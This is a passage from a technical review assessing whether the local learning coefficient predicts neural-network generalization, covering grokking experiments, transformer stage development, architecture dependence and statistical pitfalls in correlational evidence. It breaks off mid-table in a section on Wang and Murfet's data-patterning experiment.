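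At the same r, the two networks have the same Hessian trace, but the generalizing one has a smaller norm once there are enough training examples. Harwani does not compute the LLC, but it follows from the construction. Each unit in the memorizing network affects a different training example, so with n examples the loss is a sum of n independent squares and the LLC is λ = n/2.

In the generalizing network, examples with the same first two numbers share one unit. Near the solution, each unit's output is a linear function of the remaining d − 2 numbers plus a constant, so the data can constrain only d − 1 combinations of its weights. With four units and enough varied examples, λ = 4(d − 1)/2. The table uses d = 10 and n = 100.

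| Network | Scale r | Squared norm | Hessian trace | LLC of the training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | 1 | 9,200 | 12 | 50 |
| Generalizing | 1 | 16 | 12 | 18 |
| Generalizing | 100 | 120,000 | 10,000 | 18 |

The LLC correctly ranks the generalizing network as simpler at both scales. The norm does so only when the scales are equal, and the trace never does. This is a clear advantage for the LLC in theory, but weight decay can remove most of it in practice. Weight decay penalizes unnecessarily large scales, so the norm is much less arbitrary in networks trained with it than in the last row. The sampler's pull would also reduce the advantage of a practical LLC estimate.

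### A transformer in which the LLC hardly moves

*Dead-Direction Signatures* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) reports a less favorable result for the LLC. Shirodkar and Narayanan trained a one-block transformer on modular addition (p = 97) with weight decay, once for each of 30 seeds. All 30 networks grokked, at about step 6,000 on average. The table shows the factor by which three quantities changed in each phase (the larger value divided by the smaller).

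| Quantity | Before grokking | During grokking | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated LLC | 4.0 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| Smallest singular value of the activations | 43 | 2.1 | 15 |
| Mean squared gradient along the matching direction | 5.6 | 220 | 80 |

The smallest singular value measures how much a layer's activations vary in the direction where they vary least. The last row shows how sensitive the loss is to changes in that direction. Both changed far more than the LLC during and after grokking, and computing them takes a tiny fraction of the time needed for the LLC.

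The LLC changed by only about 2% while the networks went from failing on held-out pairs to solving them. The difference between its values before and after grokking was only marginally significant (p ≈ 0.05). Most of the change in the LLC came earlier, when test accuracy was still low, so it would have been hard to tell from the LLC alone when these networks generalized.

The weight norm and Hessian trace can change a lot for reasons unrelated to test loss, so large changes don't make them better predictors of it. Shirodkar and Narayanan also regard the LLC as a tool for comparing the overall complexity of models, not for detecting sharp changes between checkpoints. But the earlier experiments seemed to show that the LLC could track test performance from one checkpoint to the next.

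A sampling run nine times as long gave the same ratios, so insufficient sampling is unlikely to explain the result. The strength of the pull, γ, might explain it. Shirodkar and Narayanan list γ = 300 for this task. With their rule for β and a batch size of 512, a direction contributes less than half its full value to the LLC estimate if its curvature is below about 3.7. The same threshold for Cullen and colleagues is 0.17. The two experiments also used different architectures and losses, so we can't tell from comparing them which of these differences matters. Until someone varies the settings one at a time, the close match between the LLC and the test loss can't be considered a general feature of grokking.

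### How long a network takes to grok

A measure would be more useful if it could predict the length of the delay. Cullen and colleagues define grokking severity as the average distance between training and validation accuracy over the whole run:

severity = (1/T) · Σ |training accuracy − validation accuracy|

Here T is the number of epochs, and the sum is over all of them. They set the severity to zero if the final validation accuracy is below 95%. Suppose a network fits its training data almost at once but stays at 2% validation accuracy for the first 40,000 of 100,000 epochs, then reaches 100%. Its severity is 0.4 × 0.98, or about 0.39. If it generalizes after 10,000 epochs instead, its severity is about 0.10. A network that never generalizes has the same severity, zero, as one that generalizes immediately, so severity is informative only for runs that generalize.

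At higher learning rates, both grokking severity and peak LLC were lower. Cullen and colleagues infer that high learning rates may keep training away from regions with a high LLC and so shorten the time spent memorizing. They call this connection interpretive and do not derive it from the theory. They plot severity and peak LLC separately against the learning rate, so the plots don't show whether peak LLC predicts severity among networks with the same learning rate. A higher learning rate also moves the weights farther in each epoch, which could shorten the delay by itself.

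Anish Lakkapragada's *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tests a more specific prediction. He trained 500 networks with p = 53 on 40% of the pairs (n = 1,124), and 168 of them grokked. For those, he estimated the LLC before and after grokking and calculated the change in free energy. Training loss is almost zero at both points, so this change is mostly the difference in LLC multiplied by log n. Since log n is about 7, a drop of 10 in the LLC lowers the free energy by about 70.

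Lakkapragada proposed that the logarithm of the time to grok depends linearly on the change in free energy, by analogy with the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to temperature and energy. The fitted line had a negative slope, which he considers consistent with the hypothesis. However, its R² was low, so the change in free energy explained little of the variation in timing.

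The slope's sign is hard to interpret. The printed formula implies a positive slope if the effective inverse temperature is positive, and Lakkapragada defines the change in free energy as the earlier value minus the later one but then treats it as negative. The analogy with the Arrhenius law is also incomplete, because in that law the speed depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, not on the difference between their energies. Lakkapragada leaves estimating such barriers to future work. In a second experiment, on small networks called toy models of superposition, the sign of the slope depended on how he detected the transitions.

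Even a strong relationship would not have been a forecast, because the calculation uses an LLC estimate from after grokking. A better test could have been to compare the LLC after memorization in the 332 networks that did not grok with that in the 168 that did. If the two groups had differed, the LLC would have predicted which networks were going to generalize. However, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC only for the runs that grokked.

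He also mentions an unpublished comparison on a different task, fitting sine curves. A wide ReLU network that memorized the data had a lower LLC than a generalizing linear model built from sine and cosine functions. A complexity measure should be lower for the model that generalizes, although this comparison involves two very different architectures.

The weight norm has had mixed success at predicting the delay between memorization and generalization. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 14 runs with a clear delay. In every run the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization, with a median ratio of 0.42. The norm at memorization barely predicted the time to grok (rank correlation 0.06), but the speed at which it fell was predictive, and runs whose norm fell faster grokked earlier. Unlike Lakkapragada's free-energy change, this speed can be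 measured before the network generalizes.

The norm is also easier to manipulate than the LLC. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) rescales the weights after every training step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of its value at grokking, and concludes that the norm controls how long grokking is delayed. A similar experiment on the LLC would have to hold it fixed during training, which no simple rescaling can do.

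## Transformers and wider networks: where the LLC parts from weight norm and from test performance

In the modular addition experiments, the LLC and the weight norm followed much the same curve, so it was hard to tell whether the LLC added any information to the norm. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked both quantities in a small transformer trained without weight decay. For more than half the training run, the LLC fell while the norm rose.

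### Learning regression from examples

Each input to this transformer is a sequence of eight pairs (x, y), where x is a list of four random numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus some noise. Hoogland and colleagues drew new coefficients for every sequence. The network has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs, so it has to work out the coefficients as it goes, an ability called in-context learning. If the coefficients are 2, 0, 0 and 0, for example, y is about twice the first number in x, and a few pairs are enough to show this.

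The transformer has two layers and 51,717 weights. It trained for 500,000 updates, each on 256 new sequences. Because no sequence appeared twice, the loss on each new batch estimates the population loss, and there is practically no generalization gap. The experiment can therefore show how the LLC relates to test loss, but not to the gap.

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at 190 checkpoints and divided training into stages at the points where the smoothed LLC curve leveled off.

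| Updates | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | What happened in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | It learned to predict zero, the best guess without the earlier pairs |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to use the earlier pairs |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Many weights in the last normalization layer shrank to zero |
| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The shrinkage spread to earlier layers |
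| 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.6 | The researchers found no major change |

The weight norm rose in both of the stages in which the LLC fell. Other random seeds gave similar stages.

A calculation in the paper's appendix suggests how this can happen. Suppose a linear layer feeds a second layer with 64 outputs, and one component of the first layer's output becomes zero for every input. The 64 weights that multiply this component no longer affect the loss, and the LLC falls by half their number, or 32. But without weight decay, nothing shrinks those weights, so the norm need not fall.

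Hoogland and colleagues think the shrinking normalization weights lowered the LLC. By the end, the network read its predictions from only a handful of its 64 internal dimensions. They caution that the argument requires the weights to become exactly zero, and they don't know how much of the fall in the LLC it explains.

The learning rate may also have contributed. It rose steadily for the first 250,000 updates and then fell, so most of the decline in the LLC came while it was rising. In the ResNet-18 experiments, higher learning rates were associated with a lower LLC, and larger steps could also have increased the norm. Repeating the run at a constant learning rate would test this explanation. Whatever the cause, the two measures moved in opposite directions, so the LLC estimate is not simply a measure of weight norm.

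The LLC also measures something different from the Hessian trace. Hoogland and colleagues found that Hessian statistics for the same run didn't show the clear stage boundaries visible in the LLC. In particular, the trace does not seem to reflect the large fall in the LLC after update 126,000.

The LLC estimates have a weak theoretical basis, because most checkpoints are not local minima. A strong enough pull toward the current weights kept the estimates stable, but Hoogland and colleagues consider it an open problem why the method works at these checkpoints.

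### The LLC and test loss in the same runs

The LLC fell by 56.4 and the test loss fell by 0.12, so the LLC moved as one would want from a predictor of test loss, while the norm moved in the wrong direction. This is the experiment's strongest evidence for the LLC as a predictor, but it covers only part of the run.

The checkpoints at the ends of the five stages form ten pairs. The later checkpoint always has the lower test loss, but it has the lower LLC in only five pairs, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0. Four of the five pairs where it has the higher LLC include the checkpoint at update 1,000, when the network had a low LLC because it had learned almost nothing.

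Hoogland and colleagues also trained a small language model with 3.4 million weights, again in a single pass through the data. Its test loss fell in all five stages of training, by 4.47 in total, while the LLC rose in four of them. The model first learned which tokens (words or pieces of words) tend to follow each other, then common short phrases, and later how to continue patterns from earlier in the text. Of the ten possible pairs of stage ends, the LLC orders only one correctly (τ = −0.8).

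These results show that a low LLC doesn't indicate low test loss when the training loss can change. With no generalization gap, all of the improvement in test loss comes from better fit. The results aren't evidence against the LLC as a measure of complexity, because a network that has learned more structure can have a higher LLC and also fit the data better.

Under Watanabe's law, the expected excess loss is λ/n, where λ is the LLC. With 128 million training sequences, a fall of 56.4 in λ lowers this loss by less than a millionth of a nat. The law therefore can't explain the fall of 0.12 in test loss, though the LLC and test loss may be connected in some other way.

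The result also depends on the choice of test data. Between updates 75,000 and 130,000, the regression transformer's LLC fell while its performance improved on ordinary data and on sequences with unusually large coefficients. Over the same period, it became worse at predicting from inputs x with more than about three times the usual variance.

### Memorized tasks with a low LLC

Carroll and colleagues compared the LLC of two ways of solving a similar regression problem. They trained networks on a fixed set of tasks, each a list of eight coefficients, instead of drawing new coefficients for every sequence. The number of tasks, M, ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one more network trained on an unlimited supply.

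A network can memorize the M tasks and predict with a weighted average of them, giving more weight to those that fit the earlier pairs well. At this experiment's noise level, a task whose total squared error on those pairs is 0.1 gets about 55 times the weight of a task with an error of 1.1. The network can instead use ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. This method ignores which tasks appeared in training and works equally well on new ones.

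The fully trained networks behaved like the memorizing method when trained on up to 128 tasks and like ridge regression when trained on 362 or more, with mixed results in between. Networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks came close to ridge regression partway through training and then shifted to memorization, so their loss on new tasks fell and then rose.

The LLC of the networks that memorized increased with the number of tasks. It was below that of the ridge networks when there were few tasks and above it when there were more. This makes sense when there is only one task (M = 1), because the best predictor then multiplies x by one fixed list of coefficients and doesn't need the earlier pairs.

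Whether the lower LLC belongs to the better solution therefore depends on both the number of tasks and the test:

| Number of training tasks | Solution with the lower LLC | Lower loss on new sequences from the training tasks | Lower loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Memorizing | Memorizing | Ridge |
| Intermediate | Ridge | Memorizing | Ridge |

When a transformer is trained on few tasks, the solution with the lower LLC performs better on data like the training data but worse on new tasks. The reverse is true with an intermediate number of tasks. Whether a low LLC predicts good generalization therefore depends on the number of training tasks and on whether the model is tested on new ones.

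The comparison is indirect because the ridge estimate comes from networks trained on many tasks, while the memorizing estimates come from networks trained on few. The LLC depends on the training distribution, so ridge regression might have a different LLC on the smaller sets of tasks. The memorizing networks' LLC also stopped rising once the number of tasks exceeded 32, which Carroll and colleagues take as a sign that these networks may not have fully memorized their tasks.

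Carroll and colleagues do not use the LLC alone to predict test loss. They explain the switch from ridge regression to memorization by analogy with the trade-off between loss and LLC in the free energy. They note that this trade-off does not explain changes that lower the LLC, such as grokking.

### The LLC of a wider network

Carroll and colleagues could not assign an LLC to ridge regression itself, because the LLC depends on the architecture that implements a method. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen and colleagues show how strong this dependence can be. They derive the LLC for the networks they trained on modular addition, which have two layers and square the input to every hidden unit.

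The derivation counts the directions in weight space that change the network's function. For addition modulo p, each hidden unit has 2p incoming weights, one for each possible value of each of the two numbers, and p outgoing weights, one for each answer. That makes 3p weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by some factor and dividing the outgoing ones by its square leaves the function unchanged, so 3p − 1 directions remain. If the K hidden units are independent of each other and the loss is quadratic in every remaining direction, each direction contributes 1/2:

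λ = K(3p − 1)/2

For p = 53 and K = 1,024, this gives λ = 80,896. The network has 162,816 weights, so in this generic case the LLC is only about 0.6% below half the parameter count (81,408).

Cullen and colleagues call the formula a reference value and say that a trained network can fall below it. At this width, a network that performs modular addition must fall below it, because the formula counts 161,792 independent directions, while the loss depends on only 148,877 numbers (53 outputs for each of the 2,809 possible inputs). The LLC estimates depend on even fewer outputs, about 60,000, because they come from the training pairs alone.

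Cullen and colleagues treat the absolute value of the LLC as uncertain up to a scale set by the sampler, so the experiments test how the LLC changes with p and K. The estimated LLC of the final network grew linearly with p and also with the number of hidden units, but networks of every width eventually generalized.

Doubling a network's width roughly doubles its LLC without making it generalize worse, which is a problem for using the LLC to compare networks of different sizes. Parameter count has the same problem, and it received a negative score in the 2019 study because larger networks tended to have smaller generalization gaps.

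Such growth is consistent with the ReLU result of Nagayasu and Watanabe, which bounds the global coefficient λ by the size of the smallest network that computes the true function. Training can end at weights where the local coefficient is much higher than the global one.

### Memorizing and generalizing networks in the formulas

Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a high LLC to a generalizing solution with a lower one. Their measurements within a training run fit this description, but their formulas fit it only under an extra assumption.

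For the memorizing solution, they assume that the incoming weights stay at their random initial values and only the outgoing weights learn. The LLC then lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, or 2,782.5 and 27,136 for the same network. The upper value is more realistic, because 1,024 hidden units with random weights should respond to the 2,809 inputs in 1,024 independent ways. The generic formula still gives the generalizing solution an LLC about three times that upper value.

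The two LLC figures differ partly because the memorizing range leaves out the 108,544 incoming weights, which the generalizing formula includes. If all the weights of the memorizing network could vary, its LLC could be much higher, which might reverse the order. The two figures therefore can't show which solution is simpler within the same model.

The extra assumption is that the generalizing network uses only some of its hidden units. Cullen and colleagues replace K in the formula with the number of units that make distinct, nonzero contributions. Each such unit adds 79 to the LLC, so the generalizing network's LLC is below 27,136 if it uses at most 343 of its 1,024 units. It is below the whole memorizing range only if the network uses at most 35.

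But even 343 may be too high, because it depends on the other 681 units adding nothing to the LLC. If their outgoing weights are zero but their incoming weights are still random, a small change in any outgoing weight changes the outputs in proportion, so each spare unit adds 53/2, or 26.5. Together they would add about 18,000 and bring the total to about 45,000, well above the memorizing value. The generalizing solution can have the lower LLC only if the spare units are more redundant than this, for example because many of them respond to the inputs in the same few ways.

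Spare units could also explain why the LLC grows with width. If each added unit contributes 26.5 without doing anything useful, the LLC still grows linearly. Cullen and colleagues instead interpret the growth as evidence that a wide network is not just a narrow one with redundant units added. The slope could distinguish the two explanations, since a fully used unit would add 79, but the sampler doesn't reliably provide the absolute LLC values needed to do this.

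### Comparing architectures

Singular learning theory allows comparisons between architectures in principle. With enough data, each model's expected excess loss is λ/n, where n is the number of training examples, so if two models can reach the same lowest loss, the one with the lower λ should do better. But the modular addition experiments have far too little data for this formula to apply. With about 1,124 training pairs, λ = 80,896 would give an excess loss of 72 nats, far more than the loss from random guessing.

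In the sine-curve comparison that Lakkapragada mentions in a footnote, the memorizing ReLU network had a lower LLC than the generalizing linear model, possibly only because their architectures differ. With enough varied data, a linear model with independent features is regular, so its LLC is half the number of features, however simple the function it has learned. A ReLU network can have a lower LLC because many of its weights have little effect near the solution. The result is a counterexample to the claim that a lower LLC always means better generalization, but it is little evidence of how the LLC would rank two ReLU networks of the same size.

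If two networks differ only in width, a higher LLC in the wider one may reflect only its size. A lower LLC would be more informative, because the LLC tends to rise with width.

In a pool like the one from 2019, this dependence on architecture could hide real predictive power. Suppose the LLC always rose with depth and width but scored 0.6 on each of the other five hyperparameters. Its scores would be −0.909 for depth and −0.171 for width, and its Ψ would be only 0.27, about half that of the best sharpness measure. Cullen and colleagues' experiments support the assumption about width, but they used only two-layer networks, so the larger reduction, from depth, is hypothetical.

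## What a correlation with test loss can and cannot establish

Someone who reports that the LLC predicts generalization may mean any of five things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The LLC tracks test loss within a training run | Many runs, to see whether the two curves also turn together when the timing differs between seeds |
| It ranks finished networks by test loss | Many separately trained networks, with the training loss reported too |
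| It ranks finished networks by the generalization gap | The same, with the training loss matched |
| It adds information beyond cheaper measures | Norms, margins and sharpness on the same networks, and predictions for networks left out of the fit |
| Lowering it improves generalization | An experiment that changes the LLC on purpose, with a way to rule out other effects of the change |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes a weaker claim that is also common, that the LLC captures differences in complexity between models trained under different settings, even when their training losses are similar. This could be true even if the LLC ranked those models in the wrong order by test loss.

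A measure that correlates with the gap may also fail to identify the best network. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 48 networks on chemistry and biology problems and tried to choose the one that would do best on data unlike the training data. They used a substitute for curvature that is quick to compute from the size of the hidden units' outputs. It correlated with the gap on most tasks, but choosing by it was not reliably better than choosing by validation loss.

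On a task about variants of the enzyme amylase, selecting by the proxy typically gave a network with 99.8% of its hidden units inactive, which predicts nearly the same value for every variant. This network had lower squared error than the one selected by validation loss in all 20 repetitions, but it could not rank the variants. Selecting by LLC might favor the same kind of network, because the weights into an inactive unit have no effect on the loss.

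### Checkpoints are not separate networks

The post *Here’s a quick interesting-seeming devinterp result* contains the grokking plot in which the LLC and the weight norm followed much the same curve. It reports that the LLC clearly tracks generalization in that run, and treats this as a good sign for applying singular learning theory to networks trained by SGD. A run like this can supply hundreds of checkpoints, but each differs only slightly from the one before.

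A standard correction shows how much this matters. Suppose two unrelated quantities fluctuate around constant averages, and successive values of each correlate at 0.98. The effective number of observations is then

n · (1 − 0.98²) / (1 + 0.98²)

For n = 190, the number of checkpoints in Hoogland and colleagues' regression experiment, this is about 4. Real training curves can be worse because they have trends, and in that case saving more checkpoints doesn't help.

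More seeds help when comparing runs, for example to test whether an early LLC peak goes with early generalization, because each run gives one independent data point. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, describes work that tracks the LLC during training as limited so far to relatively small networks, with preliminary validation.

### Test loss contains the training loss

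Since test loss is training loss plus the gap, its covariance with the LLC also has two parts:

Cov(LLC, test loss) = Cov(LLC, training loss) + Cov(LLC, gap)

If the training-loss part is 0.9 and the gap part is −0.1, the LLC rises with the test loss even though it tends to rank the gaps wrongly. Researchers can compute the training loss directly, so an LLC that only reflects it is useless as a predictor. Reporting the two parts separately would take no extra experiments.

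Comparing networks with the same training loss removes training loss as a source of the correlation, but it also prevents us from telling whether the LLC predicts the test loss or the gap. For a Bayesian learner the two should differ, because λ determines the excess test loss and ν determines the gap. To test that difference, we need a second pool of networks whose training losses vary, and we need to include training loss as a predictor.

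### One hyperparameter can move both quantities

Jiang and colleagues draw two causal diagrams that would produce the same correlation. In one, changing a hyperparameter lowers the complexity measure, which in turn narrows the generalization gap. In the other, the change lowers the measure and also narrows the gap, but the measure has no effect on the gap.

The obvious way to tell these apart is to compare networks with the same hyperparameter value. On two of Nagarsekar and colleagues' tasks, the activation proxy had correlations of −0.40 and −0.55 with the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Controlling for architecture and learning rate weakened these to −0.12 and −0.14, so most of the apparent relationship came from the training settings. Under the same controls, the proxy's correlation with the gap remained positive on the molecular tasks, at 0.16 to 0.35, but it was −0.30 on one of the protein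 tasks.

Differences in training recipe can also confound the correlation. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) compares a new complexity measure with sharpness on image models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some were trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Because mixup shifts both the generalization gap and the scale of the measures, the paper reports correlations separately for each recipe. Among the mixup models, sharpness correlated negatively with the gap.

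Controlling for hyperparameters can also hide a real effect. Suppose a higher learning rate narrows the generalization gap only by lowering the LLC, and the learning rate determines the LLC almost exactly. Among networks with the same learning rate, the LLC would then hardly vary, and its correlation with the gap would be close to zero. The LLC would add little predictive information once the learning rate is known, even though the learning rate affects the gap through the LLC.

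In their conditional mutual information test, Jiang and colleagues also assume that hyperparameters affect generalization only by changing some measurable property of the network. Even if that is right, the property may be one that nobody has measured. The LLC could pass the test because it correlates with an unknown quantity that affects generalization.

### What is left after the norm

The same question arises with a cheaper measure in place of the hyperparameter. If two networks have the same weight norm, does the one with the lower LLC tend to have the lower test loss? The partial correlation answers this when the relationships are roughly linear. Write L for the LLC, N for the norm and T for the test loss:

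r(L, T given N) = [r(L,T) − r(L,N) · r(N,T)] / √[(1 − r(L,N)²)(1 − r(N,T)²)]

Suppose the learning coefficient L, the norm N and the test loss T are each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and L and T each have a correlation of 0.9 with N. The best linear prediction from N is then 0.9N for both L and T, which leaves the residuals L − 0.9N and T − 0.9N. Each residual has variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and their covariance is r(L,T) − 0.81. Dividing the covariance by 0.19 gives the partial correlation.

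| Correlation of LLC and test loss | Partial correlation, norm fixed | Variance explained by norm alone | Variance explained by norm and LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.58 | 81% | 87% |
| 0.81 | 0 | 81% | 81% |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 81% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 81% | 91% |

The norm alone would produce a correlation of exactly 0.81 between the LLC and test loss, so even a correlation that high would not show that the LLC adds anything to the prediction. At 0.90, the LLC explains only another 4% of the variance in test loss. At 0.70, the LLC also improves the prediction, but with the opposite sign, because among networks with equal norms, a higher LLC goes with a lower test loss.

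Small differences between large correlations therefore matter, and detecting them takes a fair number of networks. An 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.47 at the 5% significance level requires about 34 independent networks. Checkpoints from a single run can't replace them, however many there are. The formula can't be applied to the grokking run because nobody published its three correlations.

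A positive partial correlation between the LLC and test loss, controlling for the norm, doesn't show that the LLC measures something different from the norm. If the norm, the LLC and test loss each correlate at 0.9 with one underlying property and otherwise vary independently, any two of them correlate at 0.81, and the partial correlation is 0.45. The LLC improves prediction in this case, but only because it is a second noisy measurement of the same property. Random error from the sampler also weakens the LLC's correlations, so a noisy estimate may seem to add nothing even when the true LLC would improve prediction.

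*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports that the Hessian trace and the LLC showed similar developmental patterns in a small language model. The trace is computed from second derivatives at one setting of the weights, while the LLC is estimated from gradients at many nearby settings, so the two methods are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the LLC estimate reflects the loss surface rather than a fault in the sampler. But the more closely they agree, the less information the LLC can add to the trace. The paper found that the trace was easier to tune and that the LLC showed the model's development more clearly.

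### Tuning until the curve fits

An LLC estimate depends on the step size, the chain length, the temperature and the strength of the pull toward the trained weights. Someone who tries many combinations and keeps the one that best matches test loss will find a correlation even if the LLC is unrelated to test loss. With 20 networks and 20 independent random measures, the highest of the 20 correlations with test loss would average about 0.4. LLC estimates from different settings on the same networks are not independent, so the effect would be smaller, but it's hard to say by how much.

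Older measures have the same problem. The polynomial study reports the best correlation over several variants of each measure, including a range of radii for sharpness. Selecting the best variant treats the competing measures alike, but it probably makes all the reported correlations too high.

Researchers can choose the sampler's settings without looking at test loss. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) looked for ranges of settings over which the LLC estimate barely changes. Furman and Lau checked their sampler against deep linear networks with known learning coefficients. Neither procedure guarantees an accurate estimate for an image classifier, but neither can produce a false correlation with test loss if the settings are fixed before anyone looks at the test results.

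### The comparison nobody has run

No large study appears to have compared the LLC with the older measures on the same networks. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* comes closest. Its roughly 40 measures include the WAIC penalty, which is related to the singular fluctuation. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, this penalty had an average Ψ of −0.08 over three architectures, compared with 0.19 for the best sharpness measure. This result is weak evidence about the LLC, for the reasons given earlier.

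A direct comparison could start from the 2019 grid and vary learning rate, batch size, weight decay, dropout, depth and width, with several seeds for each combination. It should also vary the number of training examples. *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta, 2026) analyzed a small network that learns from data labeled by another network, where the curvature at the minimum can be derived mathematically. The paper examined whether the minimum gets flatter as more data lowers the generalization error. For classification, it reliably did only when the network had many more parameters than examples. With fewer parameters than examples, the relationship could reverse. A grid with only one training-set size could miss such a change.

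Matching the training loss is harder for the LLC than for the other measures. At the stopping point used in 2019, the loss still slopes downhill, which can make the LLC estimate too low unless the sampler is pulled strongly toward the trained weights. But a strong pull makes the estimate a measure of ordinary flatness. Repeating part of the grid with squared loss, which has minima at finite weights, is a partial remedy. For networks that fit the data exactly, the true LLC of the training loss may be the same everywhere, as shown earlier, so the experiment would test the practical estimate rather than the theoretical exponent.

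The researchers would fix the sampler's settings on separate networks and publish them before computing any test results. Networks of different depth and width need different settings, so the researchers would have to fix the tuning rule and apply it to each architecture. They would also need to decide in advance when to discard failed chains and useless networks, because that decision can change the result. Nagarsekar and colleagues chose their main proxy in advance but devised their check for collapsed networks afterward, and applying the check removed the proxy's significant advantage on the amylase task.

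At least four older measures belong beside the LLC: the path norm, the margin, PAC-Bayes flatness and worst-case sharpness, the last two in their magnitude-aware forms. *Flatness After All?* (2025) suggests another rival. It tests several measures against the gap with Kendall's τ, including one that can be written as

½ · Σ log(1 + fᵢ/c)

where the fᵢ are eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix and c is a cutoff. As c falls, this sum grows at a rate of ½ · Σ fᵢ/(fᵢ + c) for each unit of log(1/c). With Hessian eigenvalues in place of the fᵢ, and c set to γ/(nβ), that rate is the LLC estimate for a quadratic loss. The two measures could therefore rank networks very similarly, and only one of them needs a sampler.

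The measures require very different amounts of compute. The table gives rough estimates for 50,000 training images. One training pass means computing the outputs and gradients for every image once, and computing the outputs alone counts as a third of a pass.

| Measure | Work per network | Cost in training passes |
|---|---|---|
| Path norm | Outputs for one artificial input | Almost 0 |
| Margin | Outputs for the training set | 0.3 |
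| PAC-Bayes flatness | 15 search steps, 10 random perturbations each | 50 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 15 search steps, 5 passes of gradient ascent each | 75 |
| LLC | 4 chains of 3,000 steps, 512 images per step | 123 |

Under these assumptions, estimating the LLC takes hundreds of times as much compute as the margin but only two or three times as much as PAC-Bayes flatness. Using smaller samples of images would reduce the compute for all the flatness measures. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes measuring the volume of a low-loss region instead of its scaling exponent, and reports that a few samples are enough, whereas LLC samplers need many passes through the data to converge.

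Computing Ψ and the worst-case sign-error for the LLC would allow comparison with the earlier studies. Neither would show whether the LLC improves on predictions from the older measures, so the comparison also needs two regressions. One would predict the generalization gap from the hyperparameters and the older measures, and the other would add the LLC. The LLC improves prediction if the second regression makes smaller errors on networks that neither regression was fitted to. Those networks should differ from the fitted ones in more than their seeds. For example, leaving out every network with the highest learning rate would test whether the relationship extends to new settings. The regressions should predict the gap in error as well as the gap in loss, because the scale of the outputs can inflate the gap in loss.

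A last score, normalized regret, would measure how useful the LLC is for choosing a network. It is 0 if the network chosen using a measure has the smallest gap in the pool and 1 if it has the largest. If the gaps run from 10 to 20 points and the chosen network has a gap of 12, the regret is 0.2. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* uses this score for the gap on corrupted or perturbed images. Average regret was 0.132 for the best sharpness measure, 0.178 for accuracy on ordinary validation images, and 0.394 for random choice.

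The LLC needs the kind of check that the same study applied to calibration error, the mismatch between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Calibration error had a regret of 0.206, which rose to 0.307 after the researchers removed what the training loss and training error already predicted. Part of its association with the gap remained, but it then chose networks less well than the training loss, which had a regret of 0.195. These figures come only from networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. The researchers did not fix this cutoff in advance, and the comparison reversed without it.

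### Changing the LLC on purpose

Even a successful prediction study would not show that lowering the LLC improves generalization. A trained network's test loss depends only on the function it computes. Adding hidden units with outgoing weights of zero does not change this function but can raise the LLC. Lowering the LLC can therefore improve generalization only if it changes which function the network learns, so an intervention has to act during training.

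The usual intervention is to add the measure to the training loss as a penalty and check whether test performance improves. A good measure can fail this test for the reasons Jiang and colleagues gave. A poor measure can also pass it, and Cheng and colleagues use weight decay as their example. It penalizes the squared norm and often improves test performance, even though the norm changes under rescaling. They conclude that a penalty can work well in particular settings even if the measure doesn't reliably predict generalization across many trained networks.

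The result may also depend on the rest of the training recipe. Harwani set out to test a claim by Han and colleagues, who had found that pushing networks toward sharper solutions delayed generalization, and concluded that flatness was necessary for it. In Harwani's modular addition runs, sharpness-aware minimization helped only in combination with weight decay. An experimenter who always used weight decay would have concluded that flatness helps, and one who never used it would have concluded the opposite. (The speedup of up to four times counts passes through the data. Each update also takes about twice the computation, so the real saving is at most about a factor of two.)

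Harwani attributes the speedup to a difference in stability. Gradient descent with step size η can settle at a minimum only if the largest curvature there is below 2/η, and the limit is lower for sharpness-aware minimization. Once weight decay has reduced the norm, the largest curvature at a memorizing solution can fall between the two limits, so ordinary training stays there while sharpness-aware training leaves. The intervention then works by making the memorizing solution unstable, which does not require flat solutions to be better or the final network to be flat.

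Penalizing the LLC directly would take a lot of computation, because each estimate requires thousands of sampling steps. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the training data instead. They trained transformers to recognize correctly nested strings of parentheses, such as "(())()". The training data left out strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are wrongly nested. A network could fit this data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by checking that the counts are equal. Its accuracy on the omitted strings is close to 1 if it learned the nesting rule and close to 0 if it learned the counting rule.

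Wang and Murfet calculated how extra copies of each training string would affect the LLC of each solution. They then generated more strings of two kinds that affected the solutions differently, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
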